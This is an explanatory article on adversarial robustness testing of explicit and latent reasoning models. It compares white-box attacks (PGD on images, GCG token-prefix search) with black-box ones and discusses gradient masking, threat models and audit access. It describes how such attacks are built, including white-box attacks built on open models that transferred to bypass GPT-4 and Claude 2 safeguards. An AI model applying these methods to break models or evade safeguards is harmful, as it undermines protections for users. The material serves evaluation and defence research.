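# White-box and black-box attacks in robustness tests of reasoning models

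## Reasoning models, attackers and what a robustness score measures

A reasoning model is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. For a school word problem, it computes the partial results before the total. A robustness test measures how well the model can still do this when someone interferes with its input. The tester acts as the attacker, changes the input without changing the correct answer, and measures how often the model now answers wrongly or how much longer it reasons than it needs to.

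A model's robustness score depends on what the attacker is allowed to see. Some testers use white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses to compute its output. Others use black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send prompts and read replies, as an ordinary customer can. The same model can score tolerably against black-box attacks and terribly against white-box ones, and researchers disagree about which score should decide whether it counts as robust.

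### Reasoning in words and reasoning in vectors

Most reasoning models, called explicit reasoning models, write out their steps as text, known as a chain of thought. Suppose Nancy returns eight overdue library books and owes 50 cents on each, plus a flat fee of two dollars. An explicit model asked for the total might write 0.50 × 8 = 4, then 4 + 2 = 6, and then give 6 as its answer. It generates this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using all the text so far as input for the next token, so the 4 from the first step is part of the input for the second.

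A latent reasoning model does some of its reasoning in vectors instead of written text. Any language model represents the state of its computation at each position as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the hidden state. Normally the model converts that vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token and feeds it back in. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that feeds the last hidden state back as the next input without picking a token. The model repeats this for several rounds between an opening and a closing marker, then writes its answer in the usual way. Each vector that takes the place of a written step is called a latent token.

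Latent reasoning is attractive because it is faster. In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason in six latent tokens instead of the 25 or so in its written chains, or the 62 to 69 when the training chains were wordier. This made the small GPT-2 model answer roughly 2.7 times faster in the terse case and 5.9 times faster in the wordy one. GPT-2 lost little accuracy, solving 43.7% of the problems in GSM8K (a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic) against 44.1% with a written chain. A Llama model of one billion parameters lost more, solving 55.6% against 61.6%. Both models are tiny by present standards. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced both methods on a model of four billion parameters, which is still small.

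Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, describe the whole family with two formulas. The first produces the latent tokens:

$$h_i = f_\theta(x_{\le T},\, h_{<i}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

Here $x_{\le T}$ is the question, $T$ tokens long, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_\theta$ for the model's computation, and $h_{<i}$ for the latent tokens so far. The second formula produces the answer, token by token, from the question, all $N$ latent tokens and whatever part of the answer already exists:

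$$y_i = f_\theta(x_{\le T},\, h_{\le N},\, y_{<i})$$

The formulas for an explicit model have the same form, with written tokens in place of the $h$'s. In both kinds of model, the intermediate steps and the answer each depend directly on the question $x$. A sentence that an attacker adds to $x$ can therefore make the answer wrong either by changing the intermediate steps or directly, without changing them.

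For the library problem, a CODI model reads the question, runs six rounds that produce six vectors, and then writes 6, which is all the user sees. Someone with access to the hidden states can learn a little more by converting each vector into the tokens it most resembles. Chen and colleagues did this for the library question and found "4", the total of the fines, among the three most likely tokens at the first position. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the latent tokens decode to 20, 7 and 27 before an answer of 9, with vectors of no obvious meaning in between. When CODI answered correctly, the decoded values matched the reference solution 97.1% of the time for problems with one intermediate step and 75.0% for those with three.

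The vectors also seem to contain more information than those numbers. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write only the decoded results as its chain of thought, it scored 34.0% on GSM8K, compared with 43.7% for CODI.

A gradient measures, for each number in the input, how much the model's output would change if that number changed slightly. Gradients cannot pass through the choice of a token, because that choice is all or nothing. Coconut's latent steps involve no such choice, and Hao and colleagues note that the chain of vectors is differentiable from end to end, which they count as an advantage for training. The same property lets an attacker with full access to the model trace a wrong answer back through every latent step to the words of the question.

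### What a threat model states

A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, what they know about the model, which changes they may make to the input, and how much effort they may use. A robustness score is close to meaningless without a threat model, since nearly any model fails against an attacker with no limits.

*ReasonBreak* (2026), for example, studies driving models that reason in words before they plan a route. The attacker wants to distort either the written reasoning or the planned path, and can read both but cannot see the model's parameters, internal states or confidence. The attacker may alter only the surface of an instruction, by changing capitals, scrambling words or adding stray characters, and may not add new commands or strings of nonsense.

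Attackers of reasoning models mainly aim either to force wrong answers or to make the system waste time and power. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current standard taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies the first as an integrity violation and the second as an attack on availability. One subtype of availability attack, the energy-latency attack, requires only the ability to send queries. Among latent models, CODI always runs six latent steps, so no input can lengthen that part of its reasoning. Hao and colleagues also tried letting their model decide when to stop, which worked about as well as a fixed number of steps but would presumably allow an attacker to lengthen the reasoning.

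Testers leave the attacker's effort vague more often than any other part of the threat model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists limits on queries, computing power and time as assumptions that directly affect the result. Most studies measure effort by counting queries. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that this treats every attack as equally demanding, although a gradient search takes far more computation than filling in a template, and proposes counting arithmetic operations instead.

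The two text attacks in Chen and colleagues have very different budgets, even though they belong to the same study. The white-box search runs for 30 rounds with a pool of 40 candidate prefixes in each, which allows up to 1,200 candidates per question. The black-box test tries 30 fixed sentences.

### Levels of access

Between replies alone and full access lie several intermediate positions, often lumped together as grey-box or partial access.

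| What the attacker has | What it adds | Usual name | Place in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only | Whether the answer came out right or wrong | Black-box | Black-box, "decision-based" |
| Output probabilities | How close the answer is to flipping | Partial access | Black-box, "score-based" |
| Visible reasoning | Where the steps go astray, and how long they run | Partial access | Query access, with no class of its own |
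| Weights and gradients | Which change to the input would do the most damage | White-box | White-box, if the attacker also knows the training data |
| Power to alter activations or training | Changes inside the model as well as to its input | White-box with control of the model | A capability, separate from knowledge |

The NIST taxonomy differs from ordinary usage, which can mislead readers who compare papers. In the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues count an attacker who receives confidence scores as black-box because the scores come back through the normal interface. But a score is much more useful to an attacker than a reply alone. If a distracting sentence lowers the probability of the right answer from 90% to 60%, an attacker who sees the scores knows to keep the sentence and build on it, whereas one who sees only replies learns just that it failed. This is a good reason to count access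 to probabilities as partial access.

NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data as well as the model. Strictly, an attacker who has the weights but has never seen the data is grey-box under this taxonomy. Researchers who attack language models rarely follow this definition. They usually call an attack white-box if the attacker can compute gradients, and the architecture and weights are enough for that.

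The last row of the table involves capability rather than knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues treat these as separate dimensions. Reading the weights is knowledge, while changing them or inserting examples into the training data is a capability. Researchers who overwrite a hidden state use a capability that no user of a hosted model has. So do researchers who use soft tokens, which are arbitrary vectors that no typed text could produce, placed directly in the input.

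Visible reasoning is an easily overlooked source of information for an attacker. *ReasonBreak* calls its attacker black-box even though the attacker reads the whole chain of reasoning. A latent reasoning model has no chain to read. Testers can therefore describe the same black-box attacker for both kinds of model, even though it gets much more information from the one with explicit reasoning. A comparison between the two kinds is fair only if the attacker ignores the chain.

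### Adaptive and non-adaptive attacks

How much an attacker knows is separate from whether the attacker uses that knowledge to tailor the attack. An attack is adaptive if the attacker adjusts it to the particular model or question, and non-adaptive if it applies the same fixed list of perturbations to every model and question.

An attacker's level of access to a model doesn't determine whether the attack is adaptive. The 30 sentences of Chen and colleagues are trivial facts such as "A week has 7 days" and "A bicycle has 2 wheels". An attacker who had the model's weights but still pasted in the same 30 sentences would be running a white-box attack that isn't adaptive. Chen and colleagues also tried a black-box search that adapted to each image question using only the answer probabilities. It altered an image, kept the alteration if the right answer became less likely, and tried again.

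Some attacks fall in between because they are fitted to the model but not to the particular input. Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations, where the attacker uses full access to a network to compute one small pattern that causes errors on most images. They also use the word "adaptive" in a narrower sense, for attacks that take account of the defences around a model, and include this in their definition of white-box. That sense suits the study of defences, but the reasoning models in these tests mostly have none, so it matters more here whether the attacker adapts to the model and the question.

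Chen and colleagues' main white-box text attack uses gradients, adapts to each question and may try up to 1,200 candidates, while their black-box text attack uses no gradients, does not adapt and tries 30. If the white-box attack does more harm, the cause may be its access to gradients, its adaptation to each question or the number of candidates it tries. Only an adaptive black-box attack that tries a similar number of candidates could separate these explanations.

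### What keeps a perturbation fair

All of this assumes that the attacker's text doesn't change the correct answer. If the attacker adds "A week has 7 days" in front of the library problem, Nancy still owes six dollars, so a model that now answers 13 is wrong. But if the attacker adds "Nancy already paid for two of the books", she owes five dollars, and a test that still used 6 as the answer key would mark 5 wrong and accept 6.

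To keep a test fair, some testers write perturbations that cannot affect the correct answer, as with the trivial facts. For images, testers usually set a numerical bound. Chen and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for most people to notice. They search within that bound using projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient in small steps.

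Text has no such natural bound, since changing one word can reverse a sentence. Vassilev and colleagues therefore name preserving meaning as a special constraint on attacks against language systems. The rules in *ReasonBreak* are meant to meet this constraint, though scrambling words is more likely to violate it than changing capitals, because word order carries meaning in English.

Attacks found by automatic search need to be checked afterwards, because the search can change the question itself. The white-box text attack of Chen and colleagues uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which swaps tokens in a short prefix until the model fails. They used a separate language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to check whether each successful prefix could alter the answer to its question. It flagged 4 of 596 three-token prefixes on GSM8K and none of the five-token prefixes on any dataset. The judge is itself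 a small model and may have missed some cases, but it would have to have missed a very large number for altered questions to explain the drops in accuracy.

### Worst-case accuracy and retained accuracy

Suppose the tester has a set $D$ of questions $x$ with right answers $a$, and a set $C$ of distracting sentences $c$. Write $c \oplus x$ for the question with the sentence in front, and $f$ for the model's final answer. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right under every sentence in the set:

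$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,a) \in D} \mathbf{1}\{\, f(c \oplus x) = a \ \text{ for every } c \in C \,\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise, so a single failure costs the whole question.

Retained accuracy is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without it. Chen and colleagues compute it over $D_0$, the questions that the model answers correctly when nobody interferes, and average over the sentences:

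$$R = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \frac{\text{number of questions in } D_0 \text{ still right under } c}{|D_0|}$$

Restricting the count to $D_0$ means that a distraction that happens to turn a wrong answer into a right one can't offset a loss elsewhere.

An invented example shows how far the two can differ. A model answers eight of ten questions correctly. The tester then repeats all ten questions with each of three sentences in front: A, "A week has 7 days"; B, "A bicycle has 2 wheels"; C, "April has 30 days".

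| Questions | No sentence | A | B | C | Right under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| 3 and 4 | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 5 and 6 | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 7 and 8 | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |

With each sentence, the model still correctly answers six of the eight questions it originally got right, so retained accuracy is 6/8, or 75%. It gets only questions 7 and 8 right regardless of which sentence is used, so worst-case accuracy is 2/10, or 20%. Both figures correctly describe the same thirty answers.

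The gap arises because the sentences break different questions. If all three sentences had broken only questions 1 and 2, retained accuracy would still be 75%, but worst-case accuracy would be 60%. Worst-case accuracy also depends on the number of sentences, because adding one can lower it or leave it unchanged but can never raise it. If each sentence broke a quarter of the solvable questions at random, the share surviving $k$ sentences would be $0.75^k$, which is about 42% after three and 0.02% after thirty. Real failures overlap a good deal, so real figures fall more slowly, but a worst-case score means little unless the reader knows how many perturbations were used.

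Random errors can look like vulnerability to attack in a robustness test. Many explicit models choose their tokens partly at random, so a model that answers a question correctly 98% of the time without an attack has only about a 55% chance of answering it correctly thirty times in a row. Latent models such as CODI are deterministic, so repetition doesn't lower their scores in this way. For a fair comparison, a tester can turn off the randomness, or repeat the unaltered question as many times as the attacked one and measure how much accuracy drops.

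Retained accuracy doesn't show the starting level. A model that falls from 90% to 63% and one that falls from 30% to 21% both retain 70%. The numerator can also be a worst-case figure instead of an average, so two papers that report accuracy relative to an undisturbed baseline can be measuring quite different things. Chen and colleagues plot accuracy as a share of the undisturbed level against the number of queries. In the example, a running worst case of that kind would go from 75% to 50% to 25% as the tester adds sentences A, B and C.

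Each measure also corresponds to a different attacker. Average accuracy applies to one who picks a sentence at random and gets one attempt. Worst-case accuracy applies to one who can try the whole list on every question and needs only one sentence to work. The second attacker is much stronger, though neither has access to the model's weights, but needs more queries and a way to tell when the model has answered wrongly.

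## The case for testing with full access to the model

Researchers who favour white-box tests treat robustness as a property of the model, regardless of who attacks it. Keeping the weights secret makes the inputs that cause failures harder to find, but doesn't remove them. On this view, testers should search for such inputs with the best tools available, which means using the weights and gradients.

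### The worst-case argument

A tester with 30 distracting sentences can compute worst-case accuracy exactly, by trying all 30 on every question. Most threat models allow far more changes than anyone could try, such as every possible prefix of five tokens. The tester then has to search for harmful changes and will miss some. Write $A^*$ for the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every permitted change, and $A_{\text{attack}}$ for the share it still answers correctly after one particular attack. Then, for any attack,

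$$A^* \le A_{\text{attack}}$$

because a question that survives every change also survives the few that the attacker tried. An attack therefore puts a ceiling on robustness but no floor under it. A weak attack leaves the ceiling so high that it says almost nothing about the model.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used set of guidelines, calls robustness "a negative goal" because claiming it means claiming that no attack works. It advises testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack.

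The argument also applies to systems that no one is trying to attack. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. Someone who deliberately looks for the failure has a much better chance of finding it. If a capable adversary tries hard and can't make the system fail, it probably won't fail by chance either.

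### Following the gradient in images: PGD

The two main white-box methods in tests of reasoning models are PGD for images and GCG for text. PGD is the simpler of the two. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the attacker picks a wrong answer and repeatedly updates a change $\delta$ to the image:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clamp}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big), \qquad \epsilon = \tfrac{4}{255}$$

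Here $\delta$ contains one number for every colour value of every pixel, $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer, and $\alpha$ is the size of a step. In each round, the attacker does three things:

1. Run the model on the altered image and compute the gradient, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would make the wrong answer more likely.
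2. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every colour value by $\alpha$ in that direction.
3. Cut back any value that has moved more than 4 (on the scale of 0 to 255) from the original.

With a step of 1 on that scale, a colour value of 120 might rise to 124 over four rounds and then stay there, or fall again if the gradient changes sign. Chen and colleagues allow 50 rounds and stop as soon as the model gives a wrong answer.

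The attacker ignores the size of the gradient because the bound applies to each colour value separately. Moving every value as far as the bound allows in its harmful direction gives the largest total effect. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If they all mattered equally and their effects added up, the gradient would let the attacker make all 150,528 small changes work in the same direction. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving a net effect equal to about $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 388, of those changes. The guided change would therefore be about 388 times as effective. Real networks don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows why changes too small to notice can have a large effect.

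Chen and colleagues tested random noise and PGD within the same bound. Without either, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an explicit reasoning model that takes images, correctly answered 72.7% of the questions in MMVP, a visual benchmark. It answered 54.0% of the questions correctly under all 50 random noise patterns tested, but only 10.9% after PGD. A tester who used only random noise would have put the upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy at 54%, about five times the limit found with PGD.

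### How a spoiled gradient can pass for robustness

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works only if the gradient leads toward inputs that break the model. A model can have many such inputs, but its gradient can still be useless to the attacker, a problem known as gradient masking. PGD then fails to find them, and the model looks robust when it isn't.

Researchers learned this from image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers all claimed they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. The masking took one of three forms. Some defences included a step with no usable derivative, some added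 randomness that made the gradient different every time, and some fed a network's output back into it so many times that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

One defence, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. The row changes only when the value crosses a threshold, so attackers could not compute a useful gradient to guide their changes to the image. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues left the model unchanged but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone reached about 50%, so the encoding had made the model weaker.

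In the designers' own tests, images made to fool a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the direct white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the white-box attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as one of five warning signs of masking. The other four are that one large step beats many small ones, random search finds failures that gradient-based attacks miss, a looser bound does no extra damage, and an attack with no bound still sometimes fails. Testers soon began to treat a defence that showed none of these signs as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* because the signs don't cover every case.

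By 2020, nearly all designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but the attacks were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more defences. One of them kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image could make the output jump. Its designers had reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that another promising image defence was not very robust. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used stronger adaptive attacks to break 12 language model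 defences, most of which had seemed almost unbreakable in tests with fixed or weak attacks.

A model with no defences can also mask gradients by accident. For example, the standard image-processing code of Qwen2.5-VL blocks the gradient before it reaches the pixels. Chen and colleagues had to write equivalent code that let the gradient through. They used it only to build the attack, then tested the altered images with the original code. A tester who didn't notice the problem could have reported that the model was very robust. Written reasoning may cause a similar problem, because a gradient search through a long chain of reasoning has to pass through an all-or-nothing choice at every token.

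### Searching for text: GCG

An attacker can't nudge a word by four parts in 255. GCG, which comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), gets around this by using the gradient only to decide which replacement words are worth trying. Chen and colleagues use it to build a prefix of three or five tokens in front of a maths question. The attacker picks a wrong answer and tries to raise a score $S$, the probability of that answer minus the probability of the right one. Each round has four steps:

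1. **Gradient.** Run the model on the prefix and the question, then trace the score back to the vector that represents each prefix token. This gives a gradient $g_i$ for position $i$.
2. **Shortlist.** Estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, how much the score would rise if that token stood at position $i$. Keep the best few for each position.
3. **Trial.** Build a batch of candidate prefixes, each with one token swapped for a token from the shortlist, and run the model on all of them.
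4. **Replacement.** Keep the candidate with the best score and start again from there, until the model answers wrongly or the rounds run out.

If $E_v$ is the vector for token $v$ and $z_i$ is the token now at position $i$, the estimate in the second step is

$$\Delta S \approx g_i \cdot (E_v - E_{z_i})$$

The estimate would be accurate for a tiny change, but swapping a whole token is a large one, so it is often wrong. The attacker therefore has to run the candidates through the model before choosing. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that GCG can also get stuck with a mediocre prefix that no single swap improves, because it always takes the best option available.

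Without guidance, the search would be hopeless. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows $128{,}000^5$, or roughly $3.4 \times 10^{25}$, different five-token prefixes. Trying them all at a million per second would take about a trillion years. Chen and colleagues run 1,200 trials, in 30 rounds of 40 candidates.

In a single round, an attacker who can replace any one of five tokens with any of 128,000 has 640,000 possible swaps. Finding the best one without a gradient would take 640,000 runs of the model. With a gradient, one forward and one backward pass are enough to rank all the swaps roughly, leaving 40 to try.

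These numbers don't prove that an attacker needs the gradient. An attacker who can see probabilities might do reasonably well by trying 40 random swaps in each round and keeping the best. Chen and colleagues tested random five-token prefixes, but they drew each one independently instead of building on the ones that helped, so their results don't show how well such a search would work.

### Why secrecy shouldn't count

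Computer security has an old rule, Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. They let a defender keep a few things secret, provided each secret is easy to replace if it leaks and nobody can extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions. A model's weights fail the first, since replacing them means training another model. The weights may also fail the second, because an attacker who sends enough queries can estimate gradients from the replies.

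Some supporters of full-access testing do not insist that the attacker have the model's weights. Athalye and colleagues say that a convincing threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries, but they leave open whether the weights may stay secret.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) extends the case from academic tests to outside audits of commercial models. Most outside audits of leading models had been black-box. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes the result depend heavily on which questions the auditors think of, and that a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't separate the model from any filters around it, so they may credit the model with robustness that comes from a filter.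 In their view, even a system that users will only query deserves a white-box audit, because that is the better way to find its problems.

Access to gradients lets auditors find attacks faster and find different kinds of attacks. Many black-box attacks use large numbers of queries to estimate the gradient, which an auditor with full access could compute directly. Black-box methods also tend to find attacks in ordinary language, while gradient searches find strings of gibberish that a person or a search without gradients would be unlikely to find.

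Auditors with access to a model's weights and activations can change its internal states directly, for example with soft tokens, and study what those states contain. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. Queries can reveal instances of this but can't rule it out. If auditors found that nothing in the model's internal state revealed the user's politics, they would have much better evidence that it doesn't happen. Auditors of a reasoning model could similarly check whether a distracting number leaves any trace in the internal state.

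Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can restore abilities that a developer tried to remove. This matters a great deal for dangerous knowledge but has little to do with whether distractions cause a model to make arithmetic errors.

Casper and colleagues survey existing work and run no experiments. Their case is strongest for images. They acknowledge that several black-box methods are competitive against language models, and that some of the most effective attacks on these models are prompts written by people. To reduce the risk that auditors leak the weights, they suggest that developers let auditors run white-box tests remotely on the developer's servers, or on site.

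### When a white-box attack fails

One objection is that a white-box test that fails to break a model proves little more than a failed black-box test does, because each shows only that one search found no successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences whose designers had all claimed robustness to white-box attacks, which supports this objection.

The problem is worse for text, where gradient attacks are much less dependable. Tan and colleagues used GCG to provoke harmful replies and succeeded 62.6% of the time against a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 4.0% against one with 20 billion. They conclude that larger models are more robust, but GCG may just be worse at searching larger models. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. They also describe a normal GCG run as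 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 trials. That is more than 200 times the 1,200 trials that Chen and colleagues allow, so surviving their attack is weak evidence of robustness.

Defenders of white-box testing reply that testers can check whether the attack is working. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of rounds to see if the result changes, loosening the bound until the attack always succeeds, and trying the attack on a model known to be weak. They also recommend running black-box attacks and looking for questions where only those succeed. A black-box tester can do some of this too, but has no stronger attack to compare against.

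Chen and colleagues' published results allow one of these checks. Five-token prefixes should do more damage than three-token ones because they give the attacker more options. Against the latent model CODI, the longer prefixes reduce accuracy on GSM8K to 3.9%, compared with 7.8% for the shorter ones. Against a small explicit model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they do no better, leaving accuracy at 61.4% compared with 60.7%. The attack may already have broken nearly every question it could, or 30 rounds may have been too few to make use of the extra tokens, in which case the explicit model is less robust than it appears. Running the search for longer would help to settle which explanation is right.

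A failed white-box attack can be informative if testers have checked the attack properly. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training below what its designers had claimed, and those designers had already tested for all five warning signs. But only a mathematical proof can guarantee a minimum level of robustness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that image classifiers with such proofs were still less robust than those with adversarial training. The proofs also generally cover only the examples that the tester checked, as Carlini and colleagues point out, and often require too much computation even for networks of modest size.

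### Inputs that an outsider might never find

The other main objection is that an attacker without the weights could never find these inputs, so they don't matter in practice. The figure of $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ prefixes supports this objection as much as it supports testing with full access. So does the claim by Casper and colleagues that blind search would almost never find gibberish attacks, because if auditors who can only send queries would miss them, most attackers would too.

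Full-access tests are relevant to outside attackers partly because outsiders don't have to search blindly. Tramèr and colleagues say that an attack that sees only a classifier's final label can do as well as a gradient attack if it runs for long enough. For images, this can easily take more than 100,000 queries, according to Carlini and colleagues. That many queries would be expensive and conspicuous, but possible. An outsider may also be able to reuse an attack built on another model, and anyone can download the weights of an open model.

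The evidence that an attacker can do as well with many queries as with the gradient comes from image classifiers, whose inputs can be adjusted in small steps, so it may not hold for text. Reusing attacks across models has worked for text, however. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, were white-box attacks built on an open model. Those attacks were designed to bypass the models' safeguards, though, rather than to disrupt their reasoning.

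Carlini and colleagues accept that a test's method should depend on its purpose. They say that someone protecting a spam filter from outsiders who can't see the model will test it very differently from someone measuring the worst case for a self-driving car. A white-box attack can show that harmful inputs exist, but the spam filter's owner also needs to know how likely anyone is to find one.

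## The case for testing with a real attacker's access

Researchers who favour black-box tests argue that testers should work with whatever the system's real attackers can see and change, because most people who rely on a reasoning model need to know how likely a real attack is to succeed. For a closed model such as GPT-5.2, that usually means black-box access.

### What attackers do in practice

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made an early version of this argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complaining that papers on defending models had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to any specific security problem. In the usual game, the attacker receives an image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues ask which real attacker would have to follow that rule. One example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match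 and has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers will put up with a cropped picture, so the pirate can crop it or film a television screen, and a defence against invisible changes to pixels would not stop either method.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" asks anyone who studies a set of limits on attackers for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of an attacker who would face those limits. It's hard to think of one who could only add a five-token gibberish prefix to a maths question. The person asking the question has no reason to add it, and an outsider who can insert text into someone else's question could probably insert a whole sentence.

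This complaint is more about which changes the attacker is allowed to make than about access to the model. Gilmer and colleagues might be satisfied by a white-box attack that produced natural sentences but not by a black-box attack limited to invisible changes. They also accept that researchers can have reasons other than security for studying small perturbations.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is more directly about access. The team, which included researchers from Meta, Norton and universities, examined 100 phishing web pages built to evade detection and the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing contest, among other evidence. They concluded that real attackers use simple tactics. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team could not identify anyone who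 had computed gradients for a real attack.

Some attackers have even less than black-box access. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) discusses software that monitors network traffic for break-ins. Outsiders can't see such a model's gradients, and its operators don't let them query it. The paper argues that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which need neither knowledge of the model nor replies from it. Someone who hides text in a web page, hoping a language model will read it, is in much the same position.

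The lack of attackers known to use gradients is weaker evidence than it may seem, because successful attackers rarely publish their methods and have little reason to try a difficult attack while an easy one works. If developers fix the easy failures, gradient attacks will become more attractive. The evidence from 2022 also comes largely from security products whose owners kept their models private.

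### When the attacker can download the model

The main reply to the realism argument is that many strong reasoning models have public weights, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and most of the Qwen3 family. Edwards and Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If a company runs an open model, an attacker can download a copy and compute gradients on it without sending the company any queries, so a realistic test of that model has to include white-box attacks.

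However, the reply doesn't justify every white-box test. The attacker still has to send ordinary text or images to the company's copy, so attacks with soft tokens or altered hidden states remain unrealistic. The company may also have trained its copy further, or added instructions and filters that the attacker can't see. Computing gradients through a model with hundreds of billions of parameters also requires expensive hardware.

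The four-month lag measures how far open models trail closed ones in capability. It doesn't mean that attackers can get the weights of a closed model, even an old one. An attacker who wants to use gradients against a closed model must build the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers.

### Which failures users will meet

Another argument for black-box tests is that optimised gibberish almost never appears in real inputs. Suppose that a share $p_k$ of the inputs to a model are of kind $k$, and that the model gets a share $e_k$ of those wrong. Its error rate in use is then

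$$E = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

Suppose 5% of questions contain an irrelevant fact, which raises the error rate on those questions by two percentage points. That adds one error per thousand questions. If one question in a million contains a gibberish prefix that always makes the model fail, that adds one error per million questions. In this example, making the model ignore irrelevant facts would prevent a thousand times as many errors as making it ignore the prefix.

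The calculation works well for accidents but less well for attacks. An attacker who has found a harmful prefix can add it to every question, so the past frequency of gibberish is a poor guide to how often it will appear in the future. The rarity of such prefixes protects a system only if attackers can't find them or have no reason to use them.

A test of the deployed system also covers the parts around the model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, whereas in practice a model is one part of a larger system. Casper and colleagues object that such a test can't separate the model from its filters. That may not matter to someone deciding whether to use the product, since the filters protect them either way, but it should matter to the developer, because an attacker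 may find a way around the filters.

### What a black-box test can establish

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors of AI systems should have at least black-box access. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's architecture, none of which shows how the finished model behaves, because developers can get quite different models from the same data or design. Queries give direct evidence about the model that people will use. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every part.

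They give four practical reasons for preferring it:

- **Confidentiality.** Auditors don't need to see trade secrets or private data, and are less likely to expose security weaknesses.
- **Untried situations.** Auditors can choose their own inputs, including extreme ones that no user has yet sent, and can test a system before its release.
- **Comparability.** Auditors can run the same test on different models and keep using it when a developer changes the architecture.
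- **Repeatability.** Auditors can query a model thousands of times. A human hiring committee would need far more time for a similar test, and its members could hide their real preferences.

Black-box tests let outside researchers compare different kinds of reasoning models. They can put the same questions to a closed model, an open one and one that reasons in latent space, but they can compute gradients only for models with available weights. If the field accepted only white-box results, most leading commercial models would have no independent robustness scores.

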